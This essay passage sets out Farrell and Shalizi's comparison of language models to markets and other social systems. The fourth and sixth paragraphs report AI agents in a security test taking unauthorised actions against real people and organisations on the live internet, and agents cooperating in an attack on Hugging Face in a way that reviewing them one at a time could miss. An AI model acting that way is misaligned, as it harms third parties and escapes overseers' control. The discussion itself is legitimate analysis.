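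Farrell and colleagues take the idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of prices. A builder who sees that copper has become expensive uses less of it, without knowing whether a mine has closed or a factory has opened. The price sums up what thousands of people know and leaves out nearly all the detail. They say a language model does something similar with text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on letters by many earlier applicants, and on the judgements of the workers who rated the model's answers. People imagine a single author because they find agents easier to think about than large systems, and they talk about "the market" as if it were an agent too.

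This differs from comparing AI agents to traders or a developer to a bank because the model itself corresponds to the market, and it changes which problems seem urgent. Farrell and colleagues ask who gains and loses when a model sums up other people's work, whether the model will make culture more uniform, and what it leaves out. They give the example of central banks, which before 2008 followed a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market. The supervisor in the saline example could make the same mistake by collecting the wrong figures. They look for remedies in the institutions people built to temper earlier technologies, such as libel law for print, and deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission for markets.

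In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi give an older example of such a summary. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners bought grain of varying quality from farmers and mixed in just enough good grain for the whole lot to reach a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how. Testing each elevator for safety would not have helped them, but a better grading system might have.

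The obvious objection to comparing AI with markets is that AI agents can break into computers, which prices can't do. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "AI"*, quotes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on a cybersecurity test that it ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. The attack on Hugging Face was much larger. Farrell and colleagues also compare AI to a library catalogue, but these systems plainly need a shutdown switch and a catalogue doesn't. Salvaggio (2026), a critic of the industry, acknowledges in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* that "the agentic turn" makes it harder to think critically about language models, though he isn't writing about Farrell and colleagues.

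Farrell and colleagues said in 2025 that large models were not agents, but allowed that future systems might be more like them. Farrell and Shalizi repeated in May 2026 that it is a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They point out that training optimises a model's parameters but the finished model is not itself an optimiser, and they cite work suggesting that models become less coherent the longer they reason. They also note that people have always attributed intentions to bureaucracies and markets, which have none.

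That reply came out before the July attack, and it answers only part of the objection. A system can do great damage without motives of its own, so whoever has to contain it needs to know what it can do and how to stop it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together, and someone who examined them one at a time, as an aircraft inspector would, could easily have missed their cooperation.
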